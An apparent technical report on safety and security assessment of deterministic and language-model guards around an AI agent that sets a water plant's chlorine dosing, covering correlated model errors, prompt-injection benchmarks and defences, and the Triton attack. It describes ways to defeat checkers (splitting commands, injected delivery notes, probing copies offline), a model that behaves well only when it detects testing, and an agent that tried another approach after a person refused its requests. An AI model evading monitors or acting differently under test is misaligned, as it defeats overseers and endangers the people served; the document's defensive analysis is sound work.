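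A test in which neither channel fails raises the bound to 0.00049, because it is evidence that the channels' failures overlap. The known pfds imply an expected 15 channel failures, and a test is more likely to miss them all if they coincide on fewer demands. The dosing plant should therefore record both guards' verdicts on every proposal, even when one guard has already blocked it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

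An operator could also use language models as extra guards, or have them write the guards. How much protection either adds depends on how much the models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using better models may therefore not make the errors more varied.

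Later studies found similar overlap on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but majority voting could not identify which one.

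One way to express the overlap is as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The formula gives 2.2 votes, and however many similar judges joined the panel, it could not exceed 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.5 votes, and found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

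These figures describe majority votes. Where any one guard can block an action, the important figure is how often all the guards are wrong at once. Kohli's judges were individually wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would predict less than one. The items were sentences on which people often disagree, so these error rates are a poor guide to those of guards on a pump, but those guards may also be wrong together more often than independence predicts.

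Models that write guards have the same weakness. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models solved 224 programming problems in five languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Five programs from the same model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed, which are also the inputs most likely to make a guard fail.

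### Choosing a second guard

The dosing operator's three main options are a second program that enforces the same rules, a program that enforces different rules, and a checker built on a language model.

A second program with the same rules can catch coding mistakes and, if it runs on separate hardware, a failed relay. It cannot catch harmful actions that the rules permit, because both programs would correctly allow them. It also adds little if an engineer has already tested the guard's three comparisons exhaustively. It would be more useful for the surrounding code, such as the code that reads the sensors and converts units, if the second team wrote its own version of that code.

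Different rules can cover harm that the existing rules miss. A second guard could compare the chlorine used each day with the water treated, or stop the pump from raising its rate when an analyser finds too much chlorine in the outgoing water. If the existing rules missed one harmful proposal in ten and the new ones caught 99 in 100 of those, overdoses within the existing rules would fall from 0.88 a year to 0.0088. The operator would have to measure the catch rate on the harmful proposals that the existing guard allows, because a rule that catches 99 percent of all harmful proposals might catch none of those.

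Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, shows that a checker's overall score can improve without improving the combination of checkers it belongs to. The study used 1,119 actions by software agents, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. One checker was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models. Adding patterns for cloud computing reduced the fixed checker's misses from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But when Yang combined the fixed checker with any three of the language models, the added patterns caught nothing that the combination had missed without them.

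A language-model checker did complement the fixed patterns. Yang compared the share of harmful actions that pairs of checkers missed:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a Claude model | 13.4 and 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Two Claude models | 10.5 percent each | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |

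Pairs of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as pairs from the same company. Yang also calculated how many independent checkers would produce each joint miss rate. Two language models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent checkers, and the fixed patterns combined with one language model were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

This is the most direct evidence that mixing kinds of guard works better than adding more of one kind, but it has limits. Yang detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but the test could not establish independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every checker missed most cases, pairs of patterns and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The fixed patterns also missed 53 percent of harmful actions in an area they were not written for, so a guard can add little even if it is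 independent of its partner. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checkers.

At the dosing plant, a language-model checker could detect that a delivery note gives a different strength for the chlorine solution, which no fixed rule covers. But it may also make the same mistakes as the model that proposes the settings. Yang did not measure that overlap, because the judges assessed a prepared list of actions. In a related study, Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

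Updating a guard can also undo diversity. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on a computer network, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent. But the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If a partner guard was weak on those same cases, the pair would protect less well after the update, despite the network's higher accuracy.

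### More guards, more false blocks

If any guard can block a proposal, every additional guard adds its own false blocks. In one of Yang's collections of verdicts, three Claude models used as judges raised false alarms on 13, 18 and 76 of 379 harmless actions. Together they flagged between 76 and 107 of these actions, or 20 to 28 percent, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which raised 76 false alarms, missed only 21 of the 560 harmful actions. In another collection, the newer Sonnet 5 raised four false alarms and missed 95 harmful actions.

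Some checkers can also refer an action to a person. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, missed 1.4 percent of harmful actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they do not. The dosing plant has nobody to review a setting every six minutes, so it would have to treat each referral as either an approval or a block.

Even a checker with few false alarms could do serious harm there. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless proposals, about the rate for Sonnet 5 in Yang's test, it makes 876 false blocks a year. If one in 100 of those blocks leads to an overdose, the checker causes 8.76 overdoses a year, as many as the model would cause with no guard. The operator could let such a checker raise an alarm but not block anything.

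Another remedy is to require two of three guards to agree before blocking. Suppose each guard misses a tenth of the hard demands, as before. Suppose also that 1 percent of harmless proposals are hard to judge, and that each guard wrongly blocks one in 100 of these. The yearly figures are:

| Arrangement | Overdoses the guards miss | False blocks | Total overdoses, if one false block in 100 causes one |
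|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 0.0088 | 8.8 | 0.096 |
| Two guards, either can block | 0.00088 | 17 | 0.18 |
| Three guards, any can block | 0.000088 | 26 | 0.26 |
| Three guards, two must agree | 0.0025 | 0.26 | 0.0051 |

With these numbers, adding a second guard that can block proposals by itself nearly doubles the total, even though it stops nine-tenths of the harmful proposals the first one misses. Voting gives by far the lowest total, though still five times the plant's target. But voting suits only guards that check the same thing. If only one of three guards checks the strength of the chlorine solution, the other two will outvote it when the decision depends on that check.

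The conflict is milder where a system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which run two different programs on separate processors. If their outputs disagree for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can land using back-up procedures. In a similar railway system near Gothenburg, disagreement turns the signals red.

The dosing plant could imitate this by closing its outlet valve after every block and supplying the town from the storage tank. With two guards and a valve that sticks once in 1,000 attempts, overdoses from false blocks would fall from 0.17 a year to 0.00017. The valve would close about 26 times a year, 17 of them unnecessarily, and each time the operator would have to correct the dose before the tank ran dry.

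## What the probabilities mean when an attacker chooses the inputs

Every figure so far for the dosing plant assumes that nobody is trying to cause an overdose. Littlewood and Rushby define a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a randomly selected demand, whereas an attacker chooses demands because they cause failures.

In the formula pfd = Σ P(x) F(x), the attacker controls P(x), the mix of demands. The guard that fails only after a flow sensor restarts has a pfd of 0.001 if one demand in 1,000 follows a restart. An attacker who can cut the sensor's power before every hostile proposal raises that to 1 without changing the guard. A deterministic guard facing an attacker who can find and produce any demand fails with probability 1 if it has a flaw and 0 otherwise.

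### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker can send messages to the model, and each message has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful proposal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 500. At one attempt per proposal, 500 attempts on the dosing agent would take 50 hours. To keep the attacker's chance below 5 percent over 500 attempts, each attempt would have to succeed no more than about one time in 10,000. An adaptive attacker, who observes the defences and changes each attempt in response, would probably succeed sooner.

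A message that failed once may succeed when the attacker sends it again, because the model chooses its output partly at random. The guard is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on a blocked proposal resubmitted in the same circumstances. An attacker gains nothing from repeated attempts if the guard's rule is sound, but one who finds a hole in the rule can exploit it every time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that failures follow a different pattern when an attacker chooses the inputs. The system's owner cannot predict when the first successful attack will come, so the wait for it resembles the wait for an accidental failure. Intruders may then exploit the same hole intensively until someone closes it. A yearly average failure rate would hide the difference between these two periods.

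An attacker can search for an input that the guard wrongly passes on a copy of the system, away from the plant. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller and assumed that attackers could buy the same product and examine it in their own laboratory. If a dosing guard wrongly passes one proposal in a million, random attempts at the plant would take an average of 11 years to find one. On a copy that handles 1,000 proposals a second, the same search takes about 17 minutes, and nothing appears in the plant's log. The operator can defend against this by testing all 321,602 combinations of settings and interlock states, which would take less than six minutes at the same speed.

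### The rate of harmful proposals

The limit of one harmful proposal in 10,000, or 8.76 a year, holds only for the operating profile. An attacker who can write something the agent reads, such as a delivery note, may make it propose harmful actions much more often, and the only certain limit is then the agent's total of 87,600 proposals a year.

At the lower figure, a guard that wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 21,900 meets its share of the target. If all 87,600 proposals in a year are harmful, the same guard lets four through, even if the attacker doesn't know which ones will succeed.

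### Models that can recognise a test

The rate of harmful proposals can also differ between testing and use without an outside attacker. If a model can detect that it is in a simulator, perhaps because the sensor readings are too smooth, it may behave differently there, in which case its test record describes only its behaviour in tests.

More tests of the same kind do not help. Suppose an assessor begins with three possibilities:

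- a 75 percent chance that one proposal in 100,000 is harmful, in tests and in use;
- a 20 percent chance that one in 10,000 is;
- a 5 percent chance that the model never makes a harmful proposal in tests but often does so in use.

After 30,000 clean proposals, the probability that the rate is one in 10,000 falls from 20 percent to 1.6 percent. The probability that the model behaves well only in tests rises from 5 to 8 percent, because such a model would produce a clean record.

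Observing the model in real operation, behind the guard, removes the clues a simulator gives that the model is being tested, but the model could still behave well for months and then change. This problem affects the evidence about the guard much less, because an engineer can read the guard's three comparisons and confirm that none of them depends on whether a test is under way.

### Attacks that defeat two checks at once

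Littlewood and Strigini apply the mathematics of diverse software to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack. As with two guards, the probability that both detectors miss the next attack is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. All these quantities depend on the mix of attacks.

Imagine that a plant uses two fallible checkers, one with fixed text patterns and one built on a language model. Three kinds of attack have occurred, and within each kind the two checkers fail independently:

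| Kind of attack | Share of past attacks | Missed by the patterns | Missed by the language model | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar command with a persuasive excuse | 49.5 percent | 1 percent | 20 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Reworded command | 49.5 percent | 20 percent | 1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Command split into harmless-looking steps | 1 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |

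Over all past attacks, each checker misses 10.9 percent, and 0.45 percent get past both. If the checkers were independent, 1.2 percent would get past both, so the pair looks better than independent and the covariance between their misses is negative. An attacker who notices the third row will start splitting commands. When half the attacks use split commands, the covariance is positive and 13 percent get past both checkers. When all of them do, 25 percent get past both, which is 56 times the original 0.45 percent.

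At that point every attack is equally hard and the covariance is back at zero, so covariance alone is a poor warning. The operator needs the joint miss rate for the worst kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, because an average depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers control.

Extra copies of a component can help a great deal or not at all, depending on the attacker's method. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that direct traffic on the internet, any one of which can keep the service going. Attacking all of them takes 13 times the work of attacking one if the attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but hardly more work than attacking one if they all have the same back door. An attacker might also corrupt a single server in a way that subverts the rest, in which case each additional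 server gives the attacker another way in.

### What remains of the bound on the guard

The bound that multiplies the model's failure probability by the guard's probability of imperfection assumes that the guard's imperfection carries no information about whether the model will fail on a given demand. This assumption fails under attack because an attacker who has found a flaw in the guard will send more hostile inputs than one who has not.

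Suppose attackers make one proposal in 100 harmful while they search for a flaw in the guard, and every proposal harmful once they have found one. An assessor who watches a plant with a sound guard sees only the rate of one in 100. Multiplying that rate by a probability of imperfection of 0.001 gives a probability of 0.00001 that a proposal is harmful and gets past the guard. But if the guard is flawed and the attackers have found the flaw, every proposal may succeed, so the probability is up to 0.001, a hundred times higher.

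The cautious course is to treat every proposal as hostile. Littlewood and Rushby derived their bound for random demands, so extending it to attacks in this way is an inference from their definition of a perfect component. The yearly average becomes

87,600 × 0.001 = 87.6,

or about 88 overdoses a year. This combines a 99.9 percent chance of none with a 0.1 percent chance of up to 87,600. The probability that a flaw in the guard ever lets a prohibited setting through is still at most 0.001, however many hostile proposals arrive and whoever chooses them.

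Only the belief that the guard has no flaw gives this protection. Under ordinary use, eight successful random tests made a frequent flaw unlikely, which was enough to bring the guard's expected overdoses within its share. But an attacker can use a rare flaw as easily as a frequent one, so a quasi-perfect guard, which may fail on one demand in 175,000, does not give this protection either.

The probability of imperfection, 0.001, also needs reassessing. Littlewood and Rushby's definition of perfection covers only operational use, so it excludes flaws that ordinary operation never triggers, but an attacker may trigger them deliberately. StJohn-Green, in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, describes a common example, in which a program receives more data than it has room for and overwrites an unrelated part of its memory. The dosing agent might never send an overlong message by accident.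 If the assessor raises the probability of imperfection to 0.01 to allow for such inputs, the average rises to 876 overdoses a year and the whole-life bound to 0.01.

Designers can keep the reassessed figure low by limiting what an attacker can send. If the agent transmits each setting as a nine-bit code, it can send only 512 different messages. With 401 possible current settings and two interlock states, that makes 410,624 cases. An engineer can test them all, including those that use the 111 codes that match no valid setting.

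Stopping the agent after the first overdose still helps under attack, but it has to happen much faster. If laboratory results arrive a month late, a flawed guard lets through fewer than one further harmful proposal on average in ordinary use, but could let through 7,300 when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Harm outside the bound

The whole-life bound covers only flaws that make the guard break its own rules. An attacker has at least five other ways to cause an overdose:

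- **Falsified sensors.** If the true flow is 150 cubic metres an hour and the attacker makes the guard read 300, a sound limit on the chlorine concentration will allow twice the safe dose.
- **Altered rules.** Someone who can write to the guard's memory or settings can raise the limit.
- **Routes round the guard.** The attacker might steal the password for the control web page or persuade the night operator to change the setting.
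- **Harm within the rules.** With the original three checks, the attacker only has to make the model leave the pump at 30 litres an hour when the flow halves.
- **False blocks.** An attacker who makes the model propose nothing but prohibited settings leaves the pump at its last setting, which can become harmful when the flow changes.

The operator assigned 0.0003 overdoses a year to shared causes and the same number to harm within the rules, based on how often sensors fail and how many harmful proposals the rules would miss. But an attacker can forge a reading and choose only proposals that the rules allow, so rules that closely match the harm become more valuable. If the guard enforces the legal concentration and receives a true flow reading, a hostile model using permitted settings can do no worse than keep the dose at the legal limit.

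Encrypting sensor messages makes them harder to forge. In the controller that Gashi and colleagues studied, three channels carry each reading and a majority decides, so an attacker needs the keys to two of them. Suppose the attacker has tried a tenth of the possible keys on every channel. If all three share a randomly chosen key, the chance that the attacker has found it is 10 percent. If each has its own randomly chosen key, the chance that the attacker has found at least two is 2.8 percent. Gashi and colleagues warn that separate keys will not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption method itself.

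### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and used software that researchers call Triton to tamper with the plant's emergency shutdown system. According to the FBI, the attackers used Triton in June and again in August, and had built it for one model of safety controller running particular versions of its internal software.

The TRITON attackers reached the safety system through the office and plant networks, according to the FBI account quoted in Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware 'will likely continue' threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. The security company FireEye found that they had gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers, as CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports.

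The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises a June 2021 indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others intended their software to make a plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The software instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried and failed to break into the computers of a US refinery company in 2018.

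The attackers set out to change the safety program rather than find a demand that it handled badly. A safety integrity level, or even a proof of correctness, applies only to the program that engineers assessed. StJohn-Green suggests that the attackers made a mistake that triggered an integrity check in the controller's triple redundancy. Unlike the dosing pump, the plant also had a safe state to fall back on.

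One remedy is to keep the safety system off the network. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) reports that after the attack at least one supplier advised customers not to leave safety systems permanently connected to the control network. The dosing guard needs some connection to the agent to receive proposals, but that connection could be limited to the nine-bit codes, and engineers could change the rules only by plugging into the guard on site.

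### What IEC 61511 requires

The standard for process plants already required consideration of such attacks when Triton appeared. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain two clauses that the 2016 edition added. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and every device connected to it. The assessment must describe the threats, vulnerabilities, possible consequences and their likelihood at every stage from design to maintenance, and determine what further protection the system needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to be resilient enough against the risks the assessment identifies.

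For the dosing guard, the connected devices would include the agent's computer, the flow sensors and any laptop engineers use to change the rules. An assessor who examined only the guard's three comparisons would not meet the requirement.

The standard leaves much of the method unspecified. Security consultants Cusimano and Gale count 479 pages in the guidance documents it cites but find no concise instructions. They recommend a workshop in which engineers, operators and security staff start from accidents in the plant's existing hazard study and ask how an attacker could cause each one. StJohn-Green objects that the standard does not say when to repeat the assessment. He argues that assessment has to be continuous because someone may discover a new vulnerability at any time.

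Compliance also seems uneven. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026), an article by another security consultant, says that companies commonly leave the duty to their IT departments. It also argues that a SIL becomes meaningless if the assumptions behind it are false. Security consultants stand to gain from this argument, but it holds for the dosing guard, because the guard's failure rate assumes that its rules are still the ones the engineers approved.

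### Adding attacks to the SIL calculation

Clause 8.2.4 requires a likelihood, and Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) try to calculate one in *Cyber LOPA* by extending layers-of-protection analysis, which normally assumes that safeguards are independent. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that attackers can undermine this independence, and *Cyber LOPA* models one way they do so. The control system and the safety system usually exchange data, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach the other.

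Let a be the probability that an attacker compromises the control system directly, s the probability of compromising the safety system directly, and t the probability of crossing from the control system to the safety system. The safety system falls to an attack with probability

s + at − sat.

The last term avoids counting twice the cases where both routes succeed. Tantawy and colleagues apply this to a chemical reactor that may overflow, with a target of one overflow in a million years. They used a real industrial control system connected to a simulated reactor. From penetration tests, a database of known vulnerabilities and a diagram of the steps an attacker would need, they put a at 0.033. They also assume one successful attack in a hundred years as a starting event. With these figures, the safety system's own pfd may be at most

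[1 − 149s − 7.6t(1 − s)] / [117(1 − s) − 7.6t(1 − s)].

The numerator is the fraction of the target left after subtracting the part due to attacks on the safety system. The 117 means that without a safety system the reactor would overflow 117 times as often as the target allows. Ignoring all attacks gives 113, so attacks on the control system alone make little difference.

Attacks on the safety system matter much more. With s at 0.003 and t at 0.0426, they use up 77 percent of the target, so the safety system must reduce the risk by a factor of about 500 instead of 113. Both factors fall within SIL 2, so an engineer who looked only at the SIL would miss the change. If s reaches 0.0067, or one in 149, attacks use up the whole target, and no safety system can meet it however reliable its hardware.

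### Whether attacks have a frequency

The calculation is sound if its inputs are. Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that they based some inputs partly on their own experience, including the 0.1 probability that an attacker gains full control of the controller's software. They also say that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from outside the organisation, and that this rate changes over time.

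StJohn-Green's more basic objection is that reliability calculations use records of how similar parts have failed and assume random, independent failures and honest staff. But attackers can cause several failures at once and use equipment in ways its designers never considered. A diagram of possible attacks includes only those its makers thought of. Suppliers also keep many vulnerabilities secret until they have a fix, so the data needed to estimate a frequency are often missing.

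Another difficulty is that the frequency of attacks may depend on the defence. Gashi and colleagues note that attackers may give up or go elsewhere if a target is harder to attack. By contrast, fitting a better guard to a pump does not slow the wear on its bearings.

Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities for deliberate attacks. The owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, and a probability can express the strength of the owner's belief. They think that rejecting probabilities because attacks are deliberate repeats the mistake in the older objection to failure rates for software. Writing the numbers down also lets other people challenge an expert's assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the amount of evidence varies greatly. Vandalism by large crowds may leave enough data for a forecast, while a single attack by a hostile government leaves almost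 none.

Cusimano and Gale also reject the claim that the likelihood of an attack is impossible to assess, since the people who protect the Olympic Games have to assess it. They divide likelihood into threat and vulnerability. But they acknowledge that no database of attack frequencies exists, and that the likelihoods from their workshops mainly serve to rank threats.

Ranking the attack paths can still guide design. In the reactor example, raising the probability of a direct attack on the safety system by 0.001 increases the required risk reduction by about 15 percent when attack probabilities are low, and by about 80 percent near the point where the risk target becomes unreachable. The same rise in the probability that an attack crosses from the control system to the safety system increases it by 7 to 37 percent. Blocking direct attacks is therefore more useful over a wide range of assumptions.

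Adding an attack frequency to the dosing plant's target is much harder to justify, because no evidence available to a water company could distinguish one successful attack a century from one every 10,000 years. If each successful attack causes a single overdose, the higher rate adds 0.01 overdoses a year, ten times the whole target. The lower rate adds 0.0001, which the operator could accommodate.

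### Claims about a stated attacker

The alternative is to leave the frequency of attacks out of the claim and state which attacker it covers. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed something close to this in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. They were dissatisfied with the Orange Book, which ranked computer systems by their safeguards, because a higher rank, much like a higher SIL, did not show how often anyone would break in.

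Littlewood and colleagues suggested measuring security against the attacker's effort instead of time. A system may run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it. Effort can include money, skill, and time spent studying the system elsewhere. An assessor could then state the average effort needed for a breach, or the probability that the system resists an attack that uses a given amount. Converting this into breaches a year requires a separate estimate of how much effort attackers will put in. They deliberately left that estimate out, since they regarded resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, while the amount of effort depends on the world around it.

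Effort is easiest to define when an attack consists of countable attempts. Gashi and colleagues, for example, count the encryption keys an attacker tries. For the dosing model, one might claim that an attacker who sends 500 messages has less than a 5 percent chance of producing a harmful proposal. The claim means little unless it also specifies the attacker's skill and access to the model. Littlewood and colleagues mention bribery as a case where effort does not resemble time, because the attacker spends the whole sum at once.

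For the guard, the claim can do without a count of attempts and specify what the attacker is able to do:

> Suppose an attacker can make the model propose anything, at any time, but cannot change the guard, falsify its inputs from the plant or reach the pump by another route. Then the probability that the guard ever passes a proposal that breaks its rules is at most 0.001.

The 0.001 has to come from an assessment that covers every message the attacker could send. The claim does not include harm from actions the rules allow or harm from wrongly blocking an action, and this attacker could still cause both.

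An operator who needs an overall figure can separately estimate how likely a more capable attacker is. If the operator believes there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will alter the guard, falsify its inputs or bypass it within 20 years, the probability that an attack gets a prohibited setting to the pump in that time is at most 0.001 + 0.02, or 0.021. Tests and proofs can support the 0.001, but the 0.02 is a judgement about people that the operator might have to revise after a single report of a new method of attack.

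## Measurements of guarded agents under attack

A claim about a stated attacker needs evidence from tests that include attacks. Most such tests use prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words and may follow either. At the dosing plant, an attacker could use a supplier's delivery note to tell the agent to run the pump at 40 litres an hour.

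A tester plants an instruction like this in an ordinary task, lets the agent work and checks whether the attack achieved its goal. The attack success rate is the share of episodes in which it did. The tester also measures the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes, to see how much the defence interferes with normal work. AgentDojo, a benchmark that many of these studies use, has four suites of simulated tools, for banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack.

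An attack success rate can be low because the model resists the attacks without help from the guard. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) found that all four of their models resisted every standard attack in the Slack suite with no rules in force, so those runs could not have exposed a weak guard. The rate can also be too high. In one test by Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo recorded 11 successful attacks on Slack although the guard had blocked every malicious call, because the benchmark scores that task by the calls an agent issues, not by their effects.

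*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences relying on the model's own judgement, such as warnings in its prompt, have mostly failed against adaptive attackers, with attack success rates rising from near zero to over 90 percent.

### Four guards of rising strictness

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares four deterministic guards on 13 tasks with 12 simulated tools, one of which changes a machine's setting. The weakest guard only lists the allowed tools. The second adds simple checks on the values in each call, and the third is a more carefully programmed version of those checks. The strictest guard gives the agent only the permissions its current task needs and restricts where confidential data may go.

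The researchers first tried 33 attack variants on the guards alone, without a language model. Some variants disguised a forbidden value, for example by hiding the attacker's address in a list of recipients. They then ran two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes for each defence:

| Guard | Variants admitted, of 33 | Smaller model: attacker's call proposed | Smaller model: attack succeeded | Larger model: attacker's call proposed | Larger model: attack succeeded |
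|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple checks on values | 18 | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Careful checks on values | 6 | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions for one task | 1 | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The careful checks admitted a third as many variants as the simple ones but did no better in tests with real models. Those tests used a fixed set of attacks with undisguised values, so they never included the variants on which the two guards differ. An attacker who varied the values would have found those variants.

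With the strictest guard in place, 2 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 against the larger one. All 14 came from a single task, in which the agent may write a report on pressure and the attacker makes it write a false one. Each task makes up 12 of the 156 episodes per model, so the larger model wrote the false report every time. Its attack success rate of 7.7 percent therefore reflects the share of such tasks in the suite, one in 13, and could have been anywhere from zero to 100 percent with a different mix of tasks.

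The larger model completed 99 percent of its ordinary tasks with or without the guard. The smaller model completed 50 percent without the guard and 71 percent with it. Without the guard, the smaller model made unauthorised changes in 40 percent of the episodes that contained no attack, and the guard stopped these changes.

These results cover two small models and attacks that did not adapt. The strictest guard permits exactly what the scoring program counts as authorised, so its low rate is partly a result of how the test is scored. The scoring program counts a report as false only if it contains the attacker's exact phrase, so it misses paraphrases.

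### Simulated attackers and human approval

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what they did not test on real models. In one simulation, the attacker fully controlled the model and tried every variant. The attacker got a severe action, such as changing a machine's setting, past the simple checks in 62 percent of episodes, past the careful ones in 8 percent and past the strictest guard in none. The strictest guard still let through less severe actions in 23 percent of episodes. These figures depend mainly on the guards' code, which the simulation actually ran.

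Other simulated results depend on assumptions about behaviour, including that prompt warnings and attack detectors weaken as an attacker keeps trying. Under that assumption, every such defence eventually failed. However, no attack succeeded against the larger real model when the researchers marked untrusted text and added a detector, although those attacks were fixed and not optimised against the detector.

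Their results on human approval also come only from simulation. The simulated reviewer initially catches 90 percent of harmful requests, but fewer when tired or flooded with requests. With a reviewer but no guard, an attacker who controlled the model got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired approved one in 92.6 percent of episodes. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, an attacker who sends 22 of them has a 90 percent chance of at least one approval.

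An approval budget refuses every request after a set number in one episode. With no guard, the share of simulated episodes with severe actions fell from 100 to 17 percent under a budget of one request, and to 37 percent under a budget of two. The one-request budget also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 99.5 to 95.4 percent. The strictest guard stopped all severe actions without a budget. When a reviewer also judged the actions this guard permitted after the agent had read untrusted text, average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale.

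Real reviewers may be much worse than the simulated one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40 percent. At that rate, an agent that made three independent requests would get at least one approved 79 percent of the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

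One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. An approval budget should therefore cover the whole episode, because an agent could get around per-action budgets by trying different actions.

### Systems with stronger guarantees

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, requires the agent to write its actions as programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type limits the effects it can have. ELBA checks each program before running it and rejects any whose type does not fit the policy. While the program runs, further checks reduce what the agent may do after it reads untrusted data.

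To make the test as hard as possible, the researchers altered ELBA so that any subagent that read an injected instruction received it as its whole task, whether or not the model would have fallen for the attack. The Slack suite pairs 21 tasks with 5 attacker goals, and the researchers ran each of the 105 pairs seven times on each of four models. ELBA resisted all 735 attacks on every model with its policy in place, compared with between 425 and 621 without it. The policy also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed under attack, from between 494 and 558 of 735 to between 294 and 351.

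CaMeL, an earlier system, has the model write its whole program from the user's request before reading any outside data, so an injected instruction cannot change the program's steps. The model must therefore know every tool's output format in advance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL agents could not do useful work until someone documented those formats. In its main published test, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Yu and colleagues report that this gap ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

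Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, apply the rules while the model is still writing. They use diffusion language models, which draft a passage all at once and refine it in repeated passes. At each pass, their program CoDA suppresses tool names, recipients and other values that the task's policy forbids. With policies that people had checked, no attack succeeded on either of two models in any AgentDojo suite, even though the attacker could try 100 versions of each injection. When another language model wrote the policies and nobody checked them, attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of banking scenarios. CoDA enforced both sets of policies the same way, so the failures came from gaps in the unchecked ones.

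*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each call against permissions derived from the user's request and traces whether untrusted data influenced it. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets when the agent had no defence and on none when PACE was in place. Some fixed attacks still succeeded against PACE. The highest attack success rate across eight benchmarks was 31 percent, for one model on one benchmark.

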